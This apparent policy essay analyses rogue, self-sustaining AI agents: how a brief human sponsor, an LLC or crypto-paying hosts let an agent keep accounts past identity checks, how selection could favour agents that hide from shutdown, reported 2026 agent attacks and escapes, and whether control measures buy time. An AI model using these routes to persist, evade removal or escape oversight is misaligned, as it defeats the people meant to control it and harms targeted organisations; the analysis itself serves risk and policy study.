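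But Bayern's company has a member on that day. Daniel could obtain the tax number, truthfully open the account as the person in charge, and withdraw from the company a month later. He is supposed to tell the tax office within 60 days if the responsible party changes, and the bank may eventually ask again who is in charge. Until each finds out that he has left, its records will still name him. Delaware charges an LLC $300 a year and cancels it after three years of non-payment, but software with a funded account can pay the fee.

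LoPucki's argument is strongest here, and the dispute over empty LLCs matters least, because Daniel doesn't need to withdraw. If he stays on as the sole member and ignores the company's mail, the company is an ordinary LLC that the agent runs. It is then legally safer than Bayern's company, since nobody can argue that it has dissolved. If Daniel dies, his membership normally passes to his estate, and the company ends up with an heir as its owner, who may well want the money.

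In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in America from reporting their beneficial owners, which removed the federal record that might have shown a company with no humans behind it. Britain, by contrast, has required new company directors to verify their identity since November 2025, and gave existing directors a year to do the same. This makes it harder to invent a director, but a willing person can verify their identity in a few minutes.

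American states have mostly legislated about AI personhood instead. Since 2024, Utah has forbidden its public bodies to recognise an AI system as a legal person. The ban doesn't cover Bayern's arrangement, in which the company is the legal person and the software directs it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer, since it would bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. A founder could still appoint a human who did whatever the software proposed.

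In the best-known practical attempt, Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, has described a foundation that would look after the bot's money and rights until the law lets an AI own them. A foundation has human directors, who can sign for the bot or refuse to.

### Is a short sponsorship enough?

Banks, hosting companies and company registers mostly verify a person only once, so a sponsor who stays for a week can pass all the initial checks. After that, the agent has working accounts that no one will look at closely for months or years.

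The agent can't easily get more accounts, though, because each new one brings a new check. Suppose Daniel opens five hosting accounts and leaves, and each has a 5 per cent chance every month of closing or demanding a fresh check. After two years the agent has about 1.5 accounts left on average, and an 18 per cent chance of having none. If all five charge the same card, they will all stop when it expires. The agent can survive for a while, but it can't grow much, and it would need to recruit somebody every couple of years just to stay the same size.

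The exception is an agent that earns cryptocurrency and rents from hosts that accept it without asking for a name. Daniel's week only gets that agent started, so it doesn't matter when his card expires.

The forecasting question suggested earlier, which counts agents that nobody has knowingly helped in the past six months, would include an agent still using the accounts of a sponsor who left a year ago. Identity checks never stopped that agent, so a high count of such agents would not show that agents can get past the checks on their own. A better version would also ask whether any account the agent still depends on is in a real person's name.

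## How much does the unsponsored case matter?

How much to worry about unsponsored agents depends on more than how many there are. Hardly anyone in this debate thinks the first ones would be catastrophic by themselves. People disagree about what the agents would become if nobody could remove them, and about whether the agents that companies deploy on purpose are more dangerous.

### A population that nobody can remove

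Segerie takes unsponsored agents most seriously. In a 2024 post, he argued that the world passes a point of no return once a model with open or leaked weights can earn enough to survive and reproduce, and can adapt well enough to avoid detection and shutdown. He estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that such an agent would lead to a gradual and irreversible loss of control.

He doesn't expect these agents to kill everyone straight away, and he thinks their number would probably level off. He worries about selection, because people delete the copies they find and the hardest to find remain. An agent that happens to look inactive during a search survives it, and so do its descendants, even though nobody designed them to hide. He expects that over enough generations this will favour agents that protect themselves and compete with people for resources. In 2024 he thought such agents might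 be six months or five years away, and he called for an international treaty to stop the models from spreading.

Segerie was much less sure about agents that can copy themselves but adapt badly. He expected the early ones to be "very dumb" and thought people could probably stop them if they caused enough disruption.

The critic who told Segerie that such agents would live at the fringes of society also objected that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. Segerie agreed, and said he expected much of the improvement to come from open-source developers, who would keep finding ways to make models smaller and cheaper to run. An agent with no sponsor could download what those developers published, but its progress would still depend on their work, and most of them would not know they were helping it.

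Agents that copy only their text files might evolve faster, since changing a file requires no training. *Personality Self-Replicators* calls them "not a likely existential threat" but compares them to computer viruses in the harm they could do and how hard they would be to shut down. It also warns that evolution could make the problem escalate quickly once it started.

Qu and colleagues add that rare agents can still be significant. Suppose a single surviving lineage can restart the whole population, and each lineage has a one in ten chance of lasting. With 100 lineages, at least one is almost certain to last. If checks reduced the number to ten, the chance that at least one lasts would still be about 65 per cent. So cutting the number of lineages by 90 per cent would remove only about a third of the risk that some population persists, although it would do much more to limit the damage in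 the meantime.

### Agents that people deploy on purpose

The critic mainly argued that rogue agents would be a small part of the risk from AI. He accepted that superintelligent agents at large would be terrible. But he thought that agents of roughly human ability would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI companies improve their models, with far less computing power. Meanwhile, people would deploy millions of other AI systems. Some of those would also be misaligned, pursuing goals their makers did not intend, and some would do very sensitive work, such as AI research.

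He compared the situation to an arms race in which the United States and China are each trying to invent a weapon far worse than a nuclear bomb. North Korea's weapons would be a real problem, but a much smaller one, and two great powers that had agreed to stop racing could easily deal with it together.

He also thought people had misunderstood why researchers test for autonomous replication. In his view, researchers introduced it as a benchmark because it roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure, and others then began to treat it as a threat in its own right. METR's researchers had likewise designed their 2023 threshold to bound the risk.

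Another participant accepted much of this but found the benchmark more useful than the critic did, because a model that can't survive on its own probably can't do most other directly dangerous things either. Once a model can survive on its own, they thought, it needs only moderate skill at improving itself for the situation to look frightening.

A less patient reply likened the critic to a man who dismisses a snake bite because the hand grenade he is holding will kill him first. The comparison is partly fair, because deploying untrustworthy AI on sensitive work is an avoidable mistake that doesn't make rogue agents safe. But anyone deciding where to spend the next million dollars still has to compare the two dangers.

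The evidence since then mostly favours the critic. In the summer of 2026, agents attacked real organisations while the agents' developers or testers were paying for the computers they ran on. No unsponsored agent is publicly known to have done anything comparable. This might only mean that sponsored agents did it first, which is to be expected since companies run so many of them on their strongest models.

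### Is this mainly a problem inside AI companies?

Some researchers go further than the critic and think loss of control is mainly a concern for the leading AI companies, or "labs". A writer who visited Constellation, an AI safety research centre in California, in August 2024 was surprised to find this view common there. These researchers expect the labs' models to stay well ahead of open ones, so the labs would run into dangerous behaviour first. The labs would then tell everyone, and either developers would stop publishing such models or governments would make them stop.

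The writer's rebuttal, from early 2025, attacked each step:

- A lab might not report what it found. Even Anthropic, whose commitments he thought were the strongest, had promised only summaries about models it had deployed, and nothing about models still in development.
- Researchers had not agreed on what would count as a serious warning, and they were already arguing about whether experiments in which models deceived their developers were worrying.
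- Other companies might carry on publishing weights, and one capable open model is enough to expose everyone.
- Governments had made no commitment to step in, and rules that covered only some countries would just move the work elsewhere.

The first point looks weaker after 2026, because both OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of what their agents had done, but it still partly holds. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI noticed anything unusual, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about it. An escape that harmed no outsider would be a much harder test of a company's openness.

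The third point has held up. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) discusses a public letter supporting open weights that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic said instead that it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. The essay notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that the letter apparently did not address this.

A researcher who works on keeping untrustworthy AI under control replied that the writer was confusing what the research assumes with what the researcher believes. He studies techniques for developers who want to reduce the risk, so his work has to assume a developer who is trying, but he does not believe that every developer will. He also argued that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the most powerful ones, have their models under control, even if others don't, because the controlled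 models can defend against the uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources.

This is a good argument for doing safety research inside the labs. As a plan for dealing with uncontrolled open models, it depends on the controlled models being stronger and on people using them for defence.

### Six months behind

The same 2026 essay estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, and gives this as a reason to think the threat of an open model taking over is limited. The rebuttal had relied on an estimate of under a year, so these estimates don't suggest that the gap is growing.

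How much a six-month lag matters depends on whether the obstacle is fixed or keeps getting harder. If an agent needs a certain level of skill to earn $2.37 an hour (the earlier estimate of what it takes to cover a whole chip at $2), an open model will reach that level about six months after a closed one, so the lag only postpones the problem. But a company that protects its network with the best closed model gets better at defending it every month, so an agent running on an open model could stay six months behind indefinitely and keep losing.

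Identity checks are mostly of the first kind, since a bank asks for the same passport whichever model is applying. Competition for customers and attacks on well-defended computers are mostly of the second kind. An agent that supports itself by breaking into neglected machines faces something in between, because many owners never install the fixes that better models find. A security consultant in the 2026 discussion estimated that at least two out of three companies could not hold off a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks, though he admitted that his customers tend to call him after something has gone wrong.

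The lag can also understate the gap if the labs have stronger models that they haven't released, or overstate it if people keep improving an open model after its release. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and by February 2025 developers could turn it into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, by training it on only about 1,000 examples. Nobody could have measured that ability when Meta published the weights, and nobody could take the weights back once it appeared. Closed weights can also leak. In early 2023, someone posted an earlier Llama model online within a week of Meta starting to share it with selected researchers.

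If the labs-only view is right about the warning, governments will have about six months to act. They have moved much more slowly than that on identity checks. The American proposal for checks on cloud customers came three years after the order calling for it, and it is still not in force. Anyone who thinks the checks matter should therefore want the rules written before a lab reports a problem, even if they take effect only afterwards. Waiting for proof makes sense only for someone who expects the lag to grow a lot or doesn't expect the checks to help.

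### Slowing AI down while rogue agents are running

Unsponsored agents might matter most if governments decided to slow AI development. Authorities can find and question the employees of a human AI project, but a population of independent agents doing its own AI research would have no employees. It might also have more skilled labour than any human organisation has had.

The participant who made this argument in 2024 guessed that quite powerful rogue agents might make a serious slowdown about 20 per cent less likely to work. If he meant a proportional reduction, a plan with a 50 per cent chance of success would fall to 40 per cent. The critic answered that a world able to stop the AI companies could easily cut off the agents' computing power too. The participant thought the critic was roughly 60 per cent likely to be right, which did not reassure him.

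Some arithmetic helps show what this disagreement depends on. Suppose the agents start with an open model six months behind the labs' best, and the labs then stop improving theirs. Suppose also that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of computing power, so an organisation with a hundredth of the computing power improves a tenth as fast. This rule is a guess, but most people expect the returns to computing power to diminish in some similar way.

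| Agents' computing power, as a share of a leading lab's | Pace compared with the lab's | Time to catch up during a complete pause |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 50 per cent | 1 year |
| 5 per cent | 22 per cent | 2 years and 3 months |
| 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 5 years |
| 0.1 per cent | 3 per cent | Nearly 16 years |

Without a pause, the agents never catch up in these rows, because the lab is moving faster. This is the critic's point, and it holds up well. The participant's point also holds up, at least for long pauses and for agents with a lot of computing power. If an agent had escaped with the leading model, it would start level with the labs and slowly pull ahead.

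After the Hugging Face attack, one writer argued that replicating agents are probably not an existential risk. He forecast that they would never control more than 1 per cent of the world's AI inference computing, the computing that runs finished models. If a leading lab used 20 per cent of the world's AI computing and the agents reached 1 per cent, the agents would be in the table's second row. He thinks the big companies' share will grow, which would push the agents further down the table. Several people answered that agents can steal computing power instead of renting it, so their share would not depend on what they could earn. But stolen computing power tends to be on small or badly run machines, and it is hard to train a strong model across thousands of them.

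In this table, identity checks on large customers matter, but checks on people renting a single chip would make almost no difference to the time the agents need to catch up. If checks on large customers cut the agents' computing power from 1 per cent of a leading lab's to 0.5 per cent, catching up would take about seven years instead of five. Efforts to protect a future slowdown should therefore focus on large orders.

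The calculation leaves out open-source developers, who may matter more than anything it includes. If a slowdown stopped the labs but let other companies keep publishing better weights, the agents could download each new model the day it came out and would not need to do any research.

The 2026 argument depends on strong models working for the defenders, and it also describes how a slowdown could backfire. If governments stopped companies from deploying their best models as well as training new ones, rogue agents would face much weaker opposition. On this view, a pause should leave existing models free to find and fix security flaws.

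### What having an owner changes

A misaligned agent inside a company has to behave well most of the time, because its owner would shut it down if it started cheating customers. One participant in the 2026 discussion pointed out that a rogue agent has no such restraint and can keep cheating as long as it is profitable. He imagined criminals hiding chips out of the authorities' reach and selling computing power for cryptocurrency to such agents, which would have suppliers but no owners accountable for them.

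Owned agents, however, have access that unsponsored ones lack. Suppose companies deploy ten million agents and one in 100,000 does something seriously wrong for three days before anyone stops it. That makes 300 agent-days of misbehaviour. If 10,000 unsponsored agents run for a year, they produce 3.65 million agent-days, about 12,000 times as many. With these invented numbers, the owned agents would be the greater danger only if they did more than 12,000 times as much harm per day. That is absurd for an agent that sends false invoices, but quite possible for one that could tamper with the training of the next leading model.

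How much the unsponsored case matters depends on the harm in question. Most people who worry about AI takeover focus on agents with access to important institutions, and for them the unsponsored case is secondary. Others worry about a long period of fraud and break-ins. One commenter on Segerie's post compared the worst case to a major solar flare, with banks failing and people no longer trusting any device that had been online. That kind of harm depends more on an agent's skill and persistence than on its position inside a company. But a criminal directing agents can cause the same harm, so the lack of an owner mainly affects how long it lasts and whether anyone can be arrested.

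Many of these agents might do little harm. A commenter on self-replicating agents noted that fraud and theft are a small part of the economy compared with ordinary trade, and thought most such agents could be ones people were glad to do business with. Dean Ball is less certain and says he doesn't know how much crime to expect by default. He thinks it depends on laws and institutions, because these affect which activities are profitable.

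Ball thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable, partly because nobody can impose good alignment on every AI company. He doesn't think banning open weights would prevent them, and he suggests that people may need more open models to defend themselves. He compares the agents' arrival to that of a new species in an ecosystem, where some species prey on others and some help others unintentionally, as trees do by producing oxygen.

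Ball's conclusion doesn't require ownerless agents to be inevitable. If there is a fair chance that some will exist, it is worth having rules under which they do better by working honestly. But even if some are inevitable, there could be ten or ten million, and Ball thinks the number could be small if operating without an owner isn't very profitable. Trying to keep the number low is compatible with his view, unless the checks also push honest agents into crime by shutting them out of every lawful way to earn.

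Public reaction is also uncertain. One commenter in the 2024 discussion gave only about a 60 per cent chance that humanity would respond cautiously and hunt down autonomous AIs. He knew of no law against such AIs existing, and he doubted that people would make much effort to stop agents that left them alone. If he is right, these agents would have years to spread, which is what worries Segerie.

### How much time the checks buy

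Gedeon, who worked with Segerie on the 2024 post, thought that requiring every provider of computing power to check its customers' identities could be quite feasible and would slow an agent's first steps "a lot". Segerie agreed that defences would slow the agents down, but doubted that customer checks could eliminate them if they could hide on ordinary laptops and cooperate with some humans. These opinions are compatible, and delaying an agent is worthwhile even if nobody can remove it later, provided that people use the extra time.

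How long the checks delay a rogue population depends on sponsors, because the wait ends when either a sponsored or an unsponsored population arrives. Suppose a lasting sponsored population would take two years to arrive on average, and stricter checks would lengthen the average wait for an unsponsored one from two years to four. The table also shows what happens if sponsored populations are rarer. It assumes that the two arrive independently and that each one's chance of arriving stays the same from month to month.

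| Average wait for a sponsored population | Average wait for the first of either kind, weak checks | With strict checks | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 10 years | 20 months | 34 months | 14 months |

Adding two years to the unsponsored route therefore gains four months in one case and fourteen in the other. Discouraging sponsors makes the checks on everyone else more valuable, and a government that did only one of the two would get much less from it.

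Four months could still help someone trying to fix security flaws before a capable open model comes out, but it would be of little use for negotiating a treaty. The time is also less useful to people who expect the labs to have far more powerful AI within a few years, since by then rogue agents would be a minor concern compared with the labs' own systems.

A few people would rather not have the delay. They argue that weak, clumsy rogue agents would be a useful warning, because they would alarm governments without doing lasting damage, and that it is better to gain experience with those first. On this view, if a check held until 2029 and then failed, the first rogue agents anyone met would be much more capable than the ones we would have met in 2027. This is a reasonable worry about any barrier that fails suddenly, but it assumes that people would notice the early agents and react to them.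 Another participant instead expected rogue agents to become a background nuisance, like spam, that everyone slowly gets used to.

Controlled experiments can provide much of the same warning as a real outbreak. The researchers who built worms that spread between test machines showed what open models could do, and they did it without releasing anything. The writer who thinks replicating agents are probably not an existential risk welcomes such experiments. They can't show how governments, banks and hosting companies would respond to a real outbreak, though those organizations could rehearse their response.
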